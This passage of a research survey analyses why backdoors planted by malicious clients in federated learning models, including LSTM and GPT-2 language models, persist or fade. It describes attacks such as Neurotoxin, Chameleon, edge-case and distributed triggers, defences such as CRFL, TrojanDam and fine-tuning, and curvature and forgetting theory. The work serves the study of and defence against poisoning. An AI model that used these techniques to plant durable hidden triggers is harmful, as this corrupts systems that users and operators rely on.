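A server can force the effect of an attack to decay by adding noise. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, proved a guarantee of this kind. In every round, their server shrinks the global parameter vector to a maximum length ρ if it is longer, then adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter. They compare the distribution of final models after an attack with the distribution that honest training would have produced. Their bound on the difference has the form

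$$C \prod_{t > t_{\text{adv}}} \Big(2\Phi\big(\tfrac{\rho_t}{\sigma_t}\big) - 1\Big)$$

The constant *C* depends on the strength of the attack in round $t_{\text{adv}}$, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Every factor is below 1, so the bound shrinks in each round after the attack, even if δ lies in every client's null space.

The theorem assumes a convex loss, which has no negative curvature, and a learning rate low enough to keep 1 − η*h* between 0 and 1. Under these conditions honest training can't enlarge δ, but the shrinking factors come only from the clipping and noise, and they are useful only when there is a great deal of noise. The bound halves in 15 rounds if ρ/σ is 2, in about 256 if it is 3 and in more than a million if it is 5. Xie and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression, partly with the MNIST handwritten digits. A logistic regression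 model for MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so even when ρ/σ is 5 the noise vector would be about 18 times as long as the parameter vector. In their experiments, training for more rounds did not increase the largest attack they could certify against. They attribute this to the factors being numerically indistinguishable from 1.

### Ordering attacks by size

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, propose a theory in which the length of the malicious update matters and its direction does not. They define the deviation of an attack as the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious update that one would expect in a given round:

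$$D = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{benign}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}] \,\big\rVert_2$$

*D* is closely related to the δ of Sun and colleagues. If a share α of the clients in a round is malicious and the server takes a plain average, the expected δ just after the attack is α times the vector whose length is *D*. *D* does not include that vector's direction.

The theory divides defences into two types. The "anvil" consists of methods that reject unusual updates or limit their influence during averaging. The "hammer" consists of methods that remove backdoors afterwards, mainly by fine-tuning the global model on a small clean dataset held by the server. Two propositions connect them to *D*:

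1. The larger *D* is, the better the anvil works, because malicious updates stand out more.
2. The smaller *D* is, the closer fine-tuning brings the global model to one trained on clean data only.

Fenaux and colleagues infer from these that each anvil stops every attack whose deviation is above a threshold $\delta_1$, and that each hammer removes every backdoor whose deviation is below a threshold $\delta_2$. An attacker facing both can succeed only with a deviation in $[\delta_2, \delta_1]$. They conjecture that some pair of defences has $\delta_2 \geq \delta_1$, which would stop every attack.

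The test used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and an attacker who sees all honest updates before sending its own. The "hammer" was fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images with limits on gradient size. The table shows how many malicious clients the attacker needed to break each defence.

| Anvil | How it works | Alone | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Clusters updates by angle, clips long ones and adds noise | 2 | more than 8 |
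| Krum | Uses only the update closest to its neighbours | 1 | more than 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | Keeps the 30% of updates that score best on three distance measures | 4 | more than 8 |
| Norm bounding | Shortens any update above a fixed length | 1 | 4 |
| Median of means | Averages random groups and takes the median of the averages | 2 | 2 |

Fine-tuning without an anvil failed against one malicious client. Against eight, the most the researchers tried, the three best combinations limited backdoor accuracy to 14%, 27% and 36%. Their main-task accuracy was between 75% and 80%, compared with about 85% for the undefended model. All three also worked on uneven data and on MNIST.

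The practical result is strong, but Fenaux and colleagues support their propositions mostly with plausible observations rather than proofs. The second, for instance, rests on the idea that larger changes take more training steps to undo. The inference to a threshold $\delta_1$ also conflicts with their own attacks. They broke median of means by multiplying the malicious updates by a factor far larger than the length of any honest update. Norm bounding shortens every long update to its limit, and a single attacker succeeded with an update at that limit. Neither defence seems to have a deviation above which attacks fail, so the interval has no upper end. These are also the two defences in the table for which adding fine-tuning did not stop the attacker.

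The experiments support the conjecture but don't prove it, because a stronger attack might still break the combinations. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on an anvil is also the best attack on the anvil and hammer together, since in both cases the attacker does best with the largest deviation that the anvil lets through. This holds only if the deviation's length is all that matters. Server-side fine-tuning follows the same recursion as honest training, with the Hessian of the loss on the server's clean data, so a backdoor might survive fine-tuning better if the attacker gave up some length for a direction in which that loss is flat.

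### Does size or direction decide survival?

Some evidence suggests that larger updates make a backdoor harder to erase. Fine-tuning with Fenaux and colleagues' method removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one client in 20, but when that client enlarged its updates, backdoor accuracy was still 87% after fine-tuning.

Other evidence suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on the direction of the malicious updates. Neurotoxin, developed by Zhang and colleagues and classed by Fenaux and colleagues as a small-deviation attack, avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, and its backdoors outlast standard ones. In a test with 100 devices per round, only 150 of 300,000 updates came from compromised devices, yet the backdoor lasted for more rounds than it had taken to insert. Similarly, Kaur and colleagues found that a backdoor's peak strength poorly predicted how long it would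 last. Their intermittent attacks posed a durable threat even though they lowered ordinary accuracy by only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.5% for continuous attacks.

The recursion can accommodate both sets of results. Suppose that δ lies along one direction and the backdoor works as long as δ is longer than some minimum. Then

$$\text{lifespan} \approx \text{half-life} \times \log_2\frac{\text{initial length of } \delta}{\text{minimum length}}$$

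A backdoor's lifespan grows with the logarithm of the update's size, but it is directly proportional to the half-life, which is longer in flatter directions. In the earlier example, making δ ten times as long adds about 22 rounds if the curvature is 1 and about 230 if it is 0.1. Making the direction ten times flatter multiplies the lifespan by ten. Scaling up an update therefore helps an attacker far more in a flat direction, but it also makes the update easier to detect.

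A real δ has components in many directions, and they fade at different rates. After 69 rounds, a component in a direction with curvature 0.1 has shrunk to half its original size, while one in a direction with curvature 1 has shrunk to less than a thousandth. Backdoor accuracy could therefore fall quickly at first and more slowly later, with the later decline depending on the components in the flattest directions.

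Neurotoxin's failure in Fenaux and colleagues' tests does not establish whether curvature affects how long a backdoor lasts. Its backdoor accuracy was only 3–4% against their three best combinations of defenses, but these include an anvil, which may have rejected the updates before fine-tuning could act on them. A direct test would compare how long backdoors last under honest training alone when the attacks have the same deviation but different curvature.

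### Absorption when trainers take turns

Seddik and colleagues use the term "absorption" for when a backdoor fades as honest trainers update the model, and ask whether the model's owner can rely on it. They study what they call community training, in which outside trainers take turns updating the owner's model, all using the same data. Because their updates aren't averaged, each honest step acts on the whole model.

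Their analysis treats training as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. How long a working backdoor lasts depends, as before, on the chances *p* and *q* of a malicious and an honest step and on π, the number of honest steps in a row that it withstands. Planting it takes τ malicious steps. The expected time for this is τ/*p* if intervening honest steps do not undo the attacker's progress, and

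$$\frac{1 - p^{\tau}}{q\,p^{\tau}}$$

if each honest step undoes all of it. These two cases are meant to bracket what happens in real training. In the long run, the share of time during which the backdoor works is the expected time it takes to drop, divided by the sum of that time and the expected time to plant it again.

The formulas are exact for the chain, but τ and π have to come from experiments. For a small patch trigger on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 50%, Seddik and colleagues set τ to 2 and π to 27. Honest trainers must then supply 28 steps in a row to remove the backdoor. If half the trainers are malicious, the expected wait is over 500 million steps. If a tenth are malicious, the expected wait is about 181 steps, but the backdoor would still work between 64% and 95% of the time because it can be replanted so quickly.

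In the 10,000-step experiment where half the trainers were malicious, absorption made almost no difference. Backdoor accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 99.8% in a baseline with a single trainer. Backdoor accuracy fell to 7.2% when the owner also audited a tenth of the steps, caught 90% of the malicious steps it audited, and reduced a trainer's chance of selection after each detection. Accuracy on the main task stayed at about 80%, and the audits added about 3% to the running time.

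Seddik and colleagues prove that under this scheme the attack's chance of success tends to zero, because repeated detections drive the malicious trainers' share of the steps to zero. Honest training therefore removes the backdoor only after the audits have largely excluded the trainers who keep replanting it. The proof depends on attackers continuing to attack, so it assumes they do not know when training will end. If they knew, they could behave honestly until just before the end and keep their full chance of selection.

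The Markov chain takes π as an input, so it cannot explain why one backdoor withstands 27 honest steps and another only five. The recursion of Sun and colleagues could in principle explain the difference. If the backdoor drops below the threshold once δ has halved, a π of 27 corresponds to an η*h* of about 0.025. Predicting π for a new trigger would require measuring the curvature along its δ beforehand and knowing how much of δ must remain for the backdoor to work.

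## Which parameters and which training data make a backdoor last?

Few studies of durable backdoors measure the curvature of the honest clients' loss. Most explain survival by which parameters honest clients seldom change or which images those clients train on, since these are easier to observe.

### Parameters that honest clients leave alone

Zhang and colleagues use an attack that changes only one weight of the global model to explain why backdoors vanish. After the attacker leaves, honest clients may push this weight back in any round. If the main task also uses the weight, each push could erase the backdoor, so the chance that the backdoor is still there falls every round. With a 5% chance of erasure per round, for example, it would be about half after 14 rounds. If honest clients never moved the weight, the backdoor would stay.

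The example matters in practice only if a network has many weights that honest clients rarely move. To support this, Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier research on compressing gradients, which found that a very small number of coordinates (the gradient's entries for single parameters) account for most of the length of the averaged honest gradient. They did not measure this concentration themselves. The finding could also hold if every weight moved at least slowly, because the length is calculated from squared entries, so small entries add little to it. If 1,000 of a million parameters have a gradient of 1 and all the others have 0.01, the 1,000 account for 91% of the squared length, even though every parameter is moving.

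Their attack, Neurotoxin, tests the idea by not changing the parameters with the largest gradients from honest clients. The table shows how this affected the backdoor's lifespan in ten tasks. "Ordinary" means that the attacker mislabelled typical images of one class.

| Task | Network | Lifespan, standard attack → Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Next word, Reddit | LSTM | 11 → 67, 17 → 70 and 18 → 54 rounds for three sets of triggers |
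| Next word, Reddit | GPT-2 | No significant gain |
| Sentiment of tweets | LSTM | About double |
| Sentiment of film reviews | LSTM | Little gain |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | ResNet18 | 116 → 279 rounds |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case | ResNet18 | About double |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | ResNet18 | 943 → 1,723 rounds |
| CIFAR-100, edge-case | ResNet18 | Not measurable, because the backdoor faded too slowly |
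| Handwritten digits, edge-case | LeNet | Large gain, with no drop below the threshold for thousands of rounds |
| Handwritten digits and letters, edge-case | ResNet9 | Marginal gain |

Neurotoxin roughly doubled the backdoor's lifespan or better in five tasks and came close in a sixth. Where it helped little, the standard backdoor was usually durable already. For some of the image tasks, Zhang and colleagues say that honest clients' training hardly erased the standard backdoor because those clients held few images related to it.

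Avoiding more parameters did not always help. On Reddit, leaving out the 1% of parameters that honest clients change most multiplied the backdoor's lifespan by 1.5 to 3. Leaving out the top 45% cut it to between 1 and 16 rounds, compared with 44 to 124 for the standard attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of fitting the backdoor into the remaining parameters. The excluded parameters are evidently useful to the backdoor too.

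The language triggers support the account most clearly. In a word-prediction network, each word usually has its own parameters in the input layer, and honest training changes them mainly when the word occurs in the text. Common words should therefore make poor triggers. When Zhang and colleagues shortened a trigger from three common words to one, the standard backdoor's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 32, while Neurotoxin's went from 123 to 122.

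A test with random noise supports the same conclusion. When the server added a little noise to every parameter, the standard backdoor's lifespan fell only from 17 rounds to 13, while Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues suggest that honest updates already disturb the parameters a standard backdoor relies on, so extra noise affects it less.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks and defences, points out that the Neurotoxin experiments used the same dataset to train the backdoor and to test it. Some of the measured durability may therefore be memory of particular examples, which may not carry over to new inputs.

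Zhang and colleagues found that Neurotoxin also made the backdoor's loss flatter. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from 899 to 210 and the trace from 2,331 to 668, while the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 to 405 rounds (the table reports a different run, which lasted 279). On the tweets, the largest eigenvalue halved, the trace fell by about 70% and the lifespan rose from 278 to 416 rounds. But they did not measure the Hessian of the honest clients' loss, so these figures don't show whether honest training leaves Neurotoxin's changes in place.

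### Filling the spare capacity

Dai and colleagues, who developed the TrojanDam defence, argue that backdoors enter federated models because honest updates do not compete for "redundant neurons", the parts of a network that matter little to the main task. In their first test, one malicious client per round planted a pixel pattern from round 800 onwards. By round 880, a version of Neurotoxin that left out 10% of the parameters had a backdoor accuracy of 66.4%, more than twice that of ordinary training.

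The attacker was still active in round 880, so the comparison measures how quickly a backdoor builds up rather than how long it lasts. The two should be related, though. If an attacker adds one unit of change per round and honest training removes 10% of the total per round, about 10 units will have accumulated after 80 rounds. If honest training removes only 1% per round, the total will be about 55.

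Dai and colleagues then looked at gradients in three ResNet18 models trained without any clients. They trained one on CIFAR-10, one on OOD images (from CIFAR-100, with random labels that they changed at intervals) and one on a mixture of both, then computed each model's gradients on the same CIFAR-10 images. In the models trained on a single source, most gradients were below 0.01 and few exceeded 0.02. The model trained on the mixture had fewer than half as many gradients below 0.0005 as either of the others. About 800 of its gradients were around 0.07 and more than 200 around 0.1, sizes that hardly occurred in the other two models.

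They conclude that the mixture activates redundant neurons, but a small gradient does not show that a parameter is unused. In the earlier example with the loss $a^2/2$, the gradient along *a* is zero at *a* = 0, although the loss depends on *a*. Training on CIFAR-10 alone brings even important parameters close to their best values, where their gradients are small. Adding OOD images pulls them away from those values. This effect can't easily explain the small gradients after training on OOD images alone, since such a network should do badly on CIFAR-10. Measuring curvature as well would help distinguish unused parameters from well-trained ones.

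TrojanDam applies the mixture idea to federated learning. At the start of every round, the server trains part of the global model on randomly labelled out-of-distribution (OOD) images, along with other OOD images that replace the main-task data it lacks. The server also limits the length of the clients' updates. Dai and colleagues tested twelve combinations of trigger and attack on CIFAR-10, with one attacker active for 600 rounds. Final backdoor accuracy was between 52% and 97% when the server only limited update length, and between 1% and 23% with TrojanDam. For two attacks that optimise their triggers, TrojanDam reduced backdoor accuracy after 100 rounds of poisoning from 79% to 31% and from 97% to 36%.

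The suppression is strong. When Dai and colleagues raised the number of randomly labelled images from 200 to 800, backdoor accuracy first reached 35% in round 2,104 instead of round 588. But main-task accuracy also fell, from 89.0% to 86.7%. This drop does not fit the explanation that the server fills unused parameters before the attacker can, because truly unused parameters could be filled without lowering main-task accuracy.

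The kind of image the server uses also affects how well a backdoor survives. Against one blended trigger, final backdoor accuracy was 23–29% when the server used varied photographs, but 56–72% when it used handwritten characters or random noise. Photographs probably work better because they activate more of the features that a backdoor uses. Memory use is a less likely explanation, because the network can only memorise random noise with random labels, which should therefore take up at least as much memory as photographs.

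Collision may therefore account for part of the effect. With ten classes and random labels, about nine in ten of the server's images have a label other than the attacker's target. Training on them should weaken the backdoor, as a later backdoor with a different target would. Labelling all the images with the attacker's target would help separate the explanations. Filled capacity should still hinder the attacker, but the images should no longer collide with the backdoor and should instead help maintain it.

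### Unused parameters or flat directions?

The loss $F = (a+b)^2/2$ shows how the unused-parameter account differs from the null-space account. Its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Honest training moves both parameters whenever *a* + *b* is not zero, so both are in use. But raising *a* by 1 and lowering *b* by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, and honest training would never undo that change. A method that ranks parameters one at a time cannot find this direction.

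At a minimum of the loss, an unused parameter, meaning one with no curvature of its own, is a flat direction along a single coordinate. The Hessian has no negative curvature there, so a zero on its diagonal forces the rest of that row and column to be zero, which puts the parameter's coordinate direction in the null space.

A comparison by Dai and colleagues suggests that individual parameters are the wrong unit to select. They let the server train 15% of the parameters, chosen either one by one or as whole convolution kernels, the small filters that detect features in an image network. Choosing kernels produced about twice as many large gradients. When attackers avoided the chosen kernels, backdoor accuracy still reached only 14–20%, which they attribute to conflict with the main task in the rest of the network.

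Larger networks do not consistently preserve backdoors for longer, as they should if spare capacity itself preserved them. Zhang and colleagues found backdoors much harder to erase from GPT-2 than from the smaller LSTM, but these networks have very different designs, and the attacks began at different stages of training. Dai and Li compared more similar designs and mostly found the opposite. For the striped-wall backdoor, the standard attack's lifespan at a 40% threshold was 215 rounds on ResNet18 but 13 on the deeper ResNet34, and the lifespan of their own attack, Chameleon, fell from 1,120 rounds to 567. But Chameleon's racing-stripe backdoor lasted longer on ResNet34.

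On this evidence, "unused parameters" seem to be more a rough guide to flat directions than a separate cause of survival. If so, once we know *H*δ for standard and Neurotoxin updates of equal length, also knowing how much honest clients use each parameter should not improve predictions of how long each backdoor lasts.

### Images with the true label and images with the target label

The honest loss is an average over training examples, so its curvature depends on those examples. Dai and Li studied how they affect a backdoor's survival. They call honest images with the poisoned images' true label "interferers" and honest images with the target label "facilitators". If the attacker wants the model to classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, ordinary cars are interferers and ordinary birds are facilitators.

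In Dai and Li's main experiment, an attacker replaced the global CIFAR-10 model in round 3,000 with one trained on seven car pictures. Dai and Li then removed certain types of image from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed cars and faded sooner when they removed birds, while removing other images made very little difference. They report these results only as curves and for one backdoor, but few other experiments change only the honest data.

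According to Dai and Li, the network represents ordinary and poisoned cars in much the same way, so training it to label ordinary cars "car" weakens the label "bird" for poisoned ones. Training on birds slows forgetting of the backdoor because it keeps reinforcing the target label. In the earlier expansion of the backdoor loss, a training step on cars makes the first-order term positive, and a step on birds makes it negative. The unused-parameter account allows honest training to leave a backdoor intact but not to strengthen it, so it does not explain why birds help.

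Chameleon makes the network represent poisoned images more like the target class and less like their true class. If similarity to interferers erases backdoors, Chameleon should help most when the poisoned images closely resemble ordinary images of their true class. The table gives some of the backdoor lifespans Dai and Li reported, in rounds, at a threshold of 50% except where noted.

| Backdoor | Standard attack | Neurotoxin | Chameleon |
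|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed pixel pattern | 912 | 1,068 | 1,501 |
| EMNIST characters, fixed pixel pattern | 193 | 336 | 427 |
| CIFAR-10, cars with striped walls | 205 | 216 | 1,106 |
| CIFAR-10, green cars | 74 | 76 | 264 |
| CIFAR-10, cars with racing stripes | 70 | 40 | 208 |
| CIFAR-100, bicycles on black | 133 | 112 | 661 |
| CIFAR-10, Southwest Airlines planes (60%) | 336 | 75 | 339 |

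(Dai and Li's text gives 264 rounds for racing stripes, the figure that their own table lists for green cars.)

Across the ten backdoors tested on ResNet18, Chameleon multiplied the standard lifespan by 3 to 5.4 for semantic triggers and by 1.3 to 2.2 for pixel patterns, but made no difference for the planes. This is roughly the expected order, because a green car still looks like a car, whereas a stamped pattern makes an image stand out and the planes are already unusual.

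In the same ten runs, Neurotoxin never doubled the standard lifespan, and in three it fell short of that lifespan. Dai and Li were testing a rival attack and may have tuned Neurotoxin less carefully than its inventors did. Even so, the results suggest that avoiding heavily used parameters does little to prolong a backdoor whose inputs closely resemble honest ones.

*SPA* offers a similar explanation for the backdoor that stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. The attack places the backdoor's features within those of the target class, so honest training on that class would not tend to remove them. This fits the role of facilitators, but it is an interpretation of the long lifespan, not a separate test.

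### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, introduced edge-case backdoors, whose rare inputs a model would normally classify correctly. Formally, a set of labelled examples is a *p*-edge-case set if

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in the set}$$

where $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs and *p* is small. Wang and colleagues exclude *p* = 0, because inputs that lie wholly outside the distribution are easier to detect. Besides the planes, their examples include sevens from an unusual set of handwritten digits and people in traditional Cretan costume.

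If interferers erase backdoors, backdoors that use images rare among honest clients should last well. With the standard attack, Dai and Li's plane backdoor lasted 336 rounds, compared with 70 to 205 for the three car backdoors on CIFAR-10. They used a threshold of 60% for the planes and 50% for the cars. A higher threshold can only shorten a lifespan, so the gap would be at least as large with equal thresholds.

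Dao and colleagues' results depend on the dataset. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided among clients by writer, an edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds and a fixed pixel pattern lasted 48. But the edge-case backdoor peaked at 94% and the pixel pattern at 68%, so the edge-case backdoor also had further to fall before it reached the 50% threshold. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of zero because it had barely reached 50%, so this result is evidence of a weak attack and almost no evidence of how quickly the backdoor faded.

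Dao and colleagues still conclude that edge-case backdoors generally persist better than fixed patterns. They argue that edge-case images have features that generalise, while a fixed pattern relies on one memorised association that is easy to disturb. Dai and Li instead argue that backdoors that use rare images last because those images have less in common with interferers. Removing the interferers from honest data would help to decide between the two explanations. If Dai and Li are right, most of the advantage of rare inputs should disappear.

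### Which durability claims hold up?

Some attacks divide a trigger among several malicious clients. In the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, each client trains on one part of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, extended this to combinations of parts in an attack called FCBA. They measured backdoor accuracy 120 rounds after the attack:

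| Dataset | DBA | FCBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 64.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 1.0% | 57.8% |

Liu and colleagues matched the total number of poisoned pixels, but FCBA used 14 malicious clients over 14 rounds, while DBA used four clients over four rounds. In control runs, spreading the poisoning of DBA's four clients over 14 rounds was enough to make the backdoor more persistent. Also dividing the poisoning among 14 clients had no clear effect. Part of FCBA's advantage therefore comes from poisoning over more rounds.

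Dao and colleagues tested older attacks under common settings. Attackers made up 10% of the clients, the server selected clients at random, and the attack ran for 300 rounds on a converged model, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. DBA peaked at 46% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on FEMNIST, so it never reached the threshold at which its lifespan would start to count. It was stronger and lasted longer when all its attackers took part at the same time, as its inventors had assumed they would. FCBA's durability may also depend on such timing, because its 14 clients each contribute one update within a short period.

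Neurotoxin and Chameleon also depend on all malicious clients training on the same data, as their original evaluations assumed. Dao and colleagues think that attackers with different data push the model in different directions, so their combined changes cover more parameters, including more that honest clients use, and honest training erases them more easily. This would follow from the unused-parameter account, but it would also follow if the loss curved more sharply along the combined change.

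Attacks that optimise their triggers seemed the most durable. On CIFAR-10, A3FL and IBA (which trains a second network to generate triggers) stayed above 50% success for almost all of the 300 rounds. But the optimised triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so they can have a long lifespan at the 50% threshold even if honest training has removed every planted change.

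Settings can matter more than the type of task. Zhang and colleagues and Dao and colleagues both attacked an LSTM on Reddit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a standard backdoor lasted 11 to 18 rounds after 40 rounds of attack. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for all 200 rounds observed after the attack. Dao and colleagues' attackers scaled up their updates and used an unusual sentence about pasta as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues' server limited the length of updates, and their triggers included common phrases.

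### What a theory has to reproduce

Some relationships recur across these studies, or have large effects where researchers have tested them. Others reverse from one experiment to the next, and a theory has to explain these reversals.

| Condition | Effect on survival | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate or more local training by honest clients | Shorter | Tenfold increases cut lifespans by 87% or more in Lachnit and Karame's experiments |
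| Lower learning rate at the server | Slower to build up, but longer | Dao and colleagues, fixed pixel pattern |
| Penalty for moving away from the global model (FedProx) | Usually longer | Dai and Li: 661 → 1,522 rounds for Chameleon |
| Attack late in training | Longer | Liu and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs |
| Longer attack | Longer | Zhang and colleagues: 11 rounds after a 40-round attack, 55 after a 100-round one |
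| Sparse instead of continuous attack | Longer in one study | Kaur and colleagues: 250 rounds to settle below 25%, against 53 |
| More classes | Longer | Zhang and colleagues: 116 rounds on CIFAR-10, 943 on CIFAR-100 |
| More variable trigger | Shorter | Dai and Li: 912 rounds for a fixed pattern, 646 and 438 for increasingly scattered ones |
| More uneven data | No consistent direction | Dai and Li; Liu and colleagues |
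| Deeper network | Often shorter, sometimes longer | Dai and Li |

The effect of the server's learning rate follows from the recursion for δ. A server with learning rate *s* multiplies the average update by *s* before adding it to the global model. If a share *r* of δ survives a round when *s* is 1, the share that survives at other values of *s* is 1 − *s*(1 − *r*). For *r* = 0.9025, the half-life of δ is about 7 rounds at *s* = 1 and about 71 at *s* = 0.1. A smaller *s* also shrinks the attacker's updates, which would explain why the backdoor takes longer to build up.

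The effect of the number of classes is harder to explain. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so about a tenth as much of the honest data shares the poisoned images' true label. If these honest images (interferers) supply most of the curvature along δ, the lifespan should rise about tenfold, and the standard attack's lifespan rose eightfold in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Dai and Li also attribute the longer lifespan to the scarcity of interferers. But honest images with the target label (facilitators) become scarcer by the same factor, which should shorten the lifespan. The explanation works only if losing interferers affects the lifespan much more than losing facilitators. Repeating Dai and Li's removal experiment with different amounts of each could measure this.

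Results on uneven data conflict even within one experiment. Researchers commonly control unevenness with a parameter α, where smaller values make clients' data less alike. At α values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, Dai and Li's bicycle backdoor lasted 661, 261 and 393 rounds with Chameleon, but 112, 230 and 214 rounds with Neurotoxin. Liu and colleagues found that FCBA persisted well at most α values but became much weaker at 0.1, where the model also did worse on its main task.

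Changing α affects how many honest clients hold images with the true or target label, which of these images the attacker has, and how well the model learns its main task. These effects can work in opposite directions, so α alone probably can't predict how long a backdoor lasts. A theory would need to account for how the relevant classes are distributed between the attacker and the honest clients.

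## Is a fading backdoor a case of catastrophic forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting usually happens when a network is trained on a new task, but honest clients in federated learning go back to training it on a task it already knows. Researchers in continual learning, where one network learns a sequence of tasks, have derived exact formulas for how much training on one task damages another. The formulas apply to backdoors if we treat the backdoor as one task and honest training as the tasks that follow. They account for several of the observations above, but they describe a model much simpler than a real network.

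### A network that is linear in its parameters

The simplification replaces the network with its tangent at some starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \phi(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)$$

The vector φ(*x*), called the features of *x*, lists how strongly each parameter affects the output for *x*. In this linearised network the features never change, so the output is a linear function of the parameters. The approximation works best for very wide networks, whose parameters change very little during training.

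The tangent kernel is the product $K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. Suppose the network takes one gradient step on an input $x'$ with label $y'$, using half the squared error as its loss. The output for another input *x* then changes by

$$\eta\,K(x,x')\,\big(y' - f(x')\big)$$

The last factor is the residual, the network's remaining error on $x'$. Training on $x'$ changes the network's output on another input only if the two inputs' features overlap and the residual is not zero.

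In a simple example, a network with two parameters is trained on two photographs. An output of 1 means "bird" and 0 means "not a bird". A photograph of a clean car, *c*, has the features (1, 0), and one of a car with a trigger, *b*, has the features (0.6, 0.8), so K(*b*, *c*) is 0.6. The attacker trains the network on *b* until its output is 1. An honest client then trains it on *c*, whose correct output is 0.

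| Stage | Change in parameters since the start | Output for *b* | Output for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After the attack | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| After one honest step with η = 0.5 | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| After honest training converges | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0 |

The backdoor loses about a third of its output even though the client never sees the trigger. The output stops falling at that point because *c* no longer has a residual.

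An attacker who also trains on *c* with its correct label keeps the backdoor at full strength. The parameters (0, 1.25) give *b* an output of 1 and *c* an output of 0, so the honest client has nothing to correct. In this model, honest training erodes a backdoor only through clean images that the network still gets at least slightly wrong. That would help to explain why backdoors disappear quickly when they are inserted early in training, when the network still has a lot to learn and the residuals are large. Real classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that never reaches zero, so even images they classify correctly continue to cause some erosion.

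The sign of the residual also matters. If the network outputs 0.9 for an ordinary bird, the residual is +0.1, and training on that bird raises the output for any triggered car whose features overlap with the bird's. This matches Dai and Li's finding that honest images with the target label slow the fading.

### Forgetting as overlap between tasks

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) extended this calculation to whole datasets. ("NTK" stands for neural tangent kernel.) The paper uses "drift" for the changes in the network's outputs on the inputs of an old task *S*, and defines the forgetting of *S* as the sum of the squares of these changes.

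Their theorem uses the singular value decomposition $\phi(X_k) = U_k\Sigma_k V_k^\top$ of each task's features. The columns of $V_k$ are perpendicular directions in parameter space that together span the features of task *k*, and $\Sigma_k$ contains the strength of each direction. After training on later tasks *k*, the forgetting of task *S* is

$$\Delta = \Big\lVert \sum_{k} U_S\,\Sigma_S\,\big(V_S^\top V_k\big)\,M_k\,\tilde y_k \Big\rVert^2, \qquad M_k = \Sigma_k(\Sigma_k^2+\lambda I)^{-1}U_k^\top$$

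Here $\tilde y_k$ contains the residuals on task *k* just before the network trains on it, and λ is the strength of a penalty on parameter movement. The singular values of the overlap matrix $V_S^\top V_k$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two tasks. Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The theorem assumes the features stay fixed through all the tasks and the network trains on each one to the minimum of its penalised squared error. In the two-photograph example with a negligible λ, the overlap is 0.6 and the residual is −0.6, so the drift is −0.36, as in the table.

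The drifts from different tasks are summed before the norm is taken, so they can cancel. Doan and colleagues point out that a later task can restore what an earlier one damaged. In federated training, one client's data might weaken a backdoor and another's strengthen it, which is one possible reason for the dips and recoveries that Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw.

They derive a simpler upper bound on forgetting from the theorem by adding up one term per later task. Each term grows with the squared cosine of the smallest principal angle, and they conclude that similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. The proof of the bound works for one later task but not for several. If two later tasks each cause a drift of 1 in the same direction, the total drift is 2 and the forgetting is its square, 4, but adding the squares of the individual drifts gives only 2. Multiplying the bound by the number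 of later tasks fixes this but makes the bound very loose after hundreds of rounds.

Experiments support the role of overlap in forgetting. On handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each task, accuracy on the first task fell further when the overlap matrix had a larger top eigenvalue. Orthogonal gradient descent, which removes the overlap by making each new update perpendicular to stored gradients from old tasks, reduced average forgetting from 29.6 to 16.5 percentage points on the rotated digits and from 22.7 to 8.3 on a sequence of tasks made from CIFAR-100. The assumption of fixed features held less well, since the tangent kernel settled after the first CIFAR task but kept changing steadily on the digits.

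### When do similar tasks interfere?

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about similarity. It studies a linear model with more parameters than it needs, which fits each task exactly before moving to the next. It assumes that no task's data matrix lengthens any vector and that a single weight vector of length at most 1 fits every task. For two tasks, it proves that the model forgets nothing about the first, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle between the tasks is 0° or 90°. After one pass through the two tasks, forgetting is greatest at intermediate angles.

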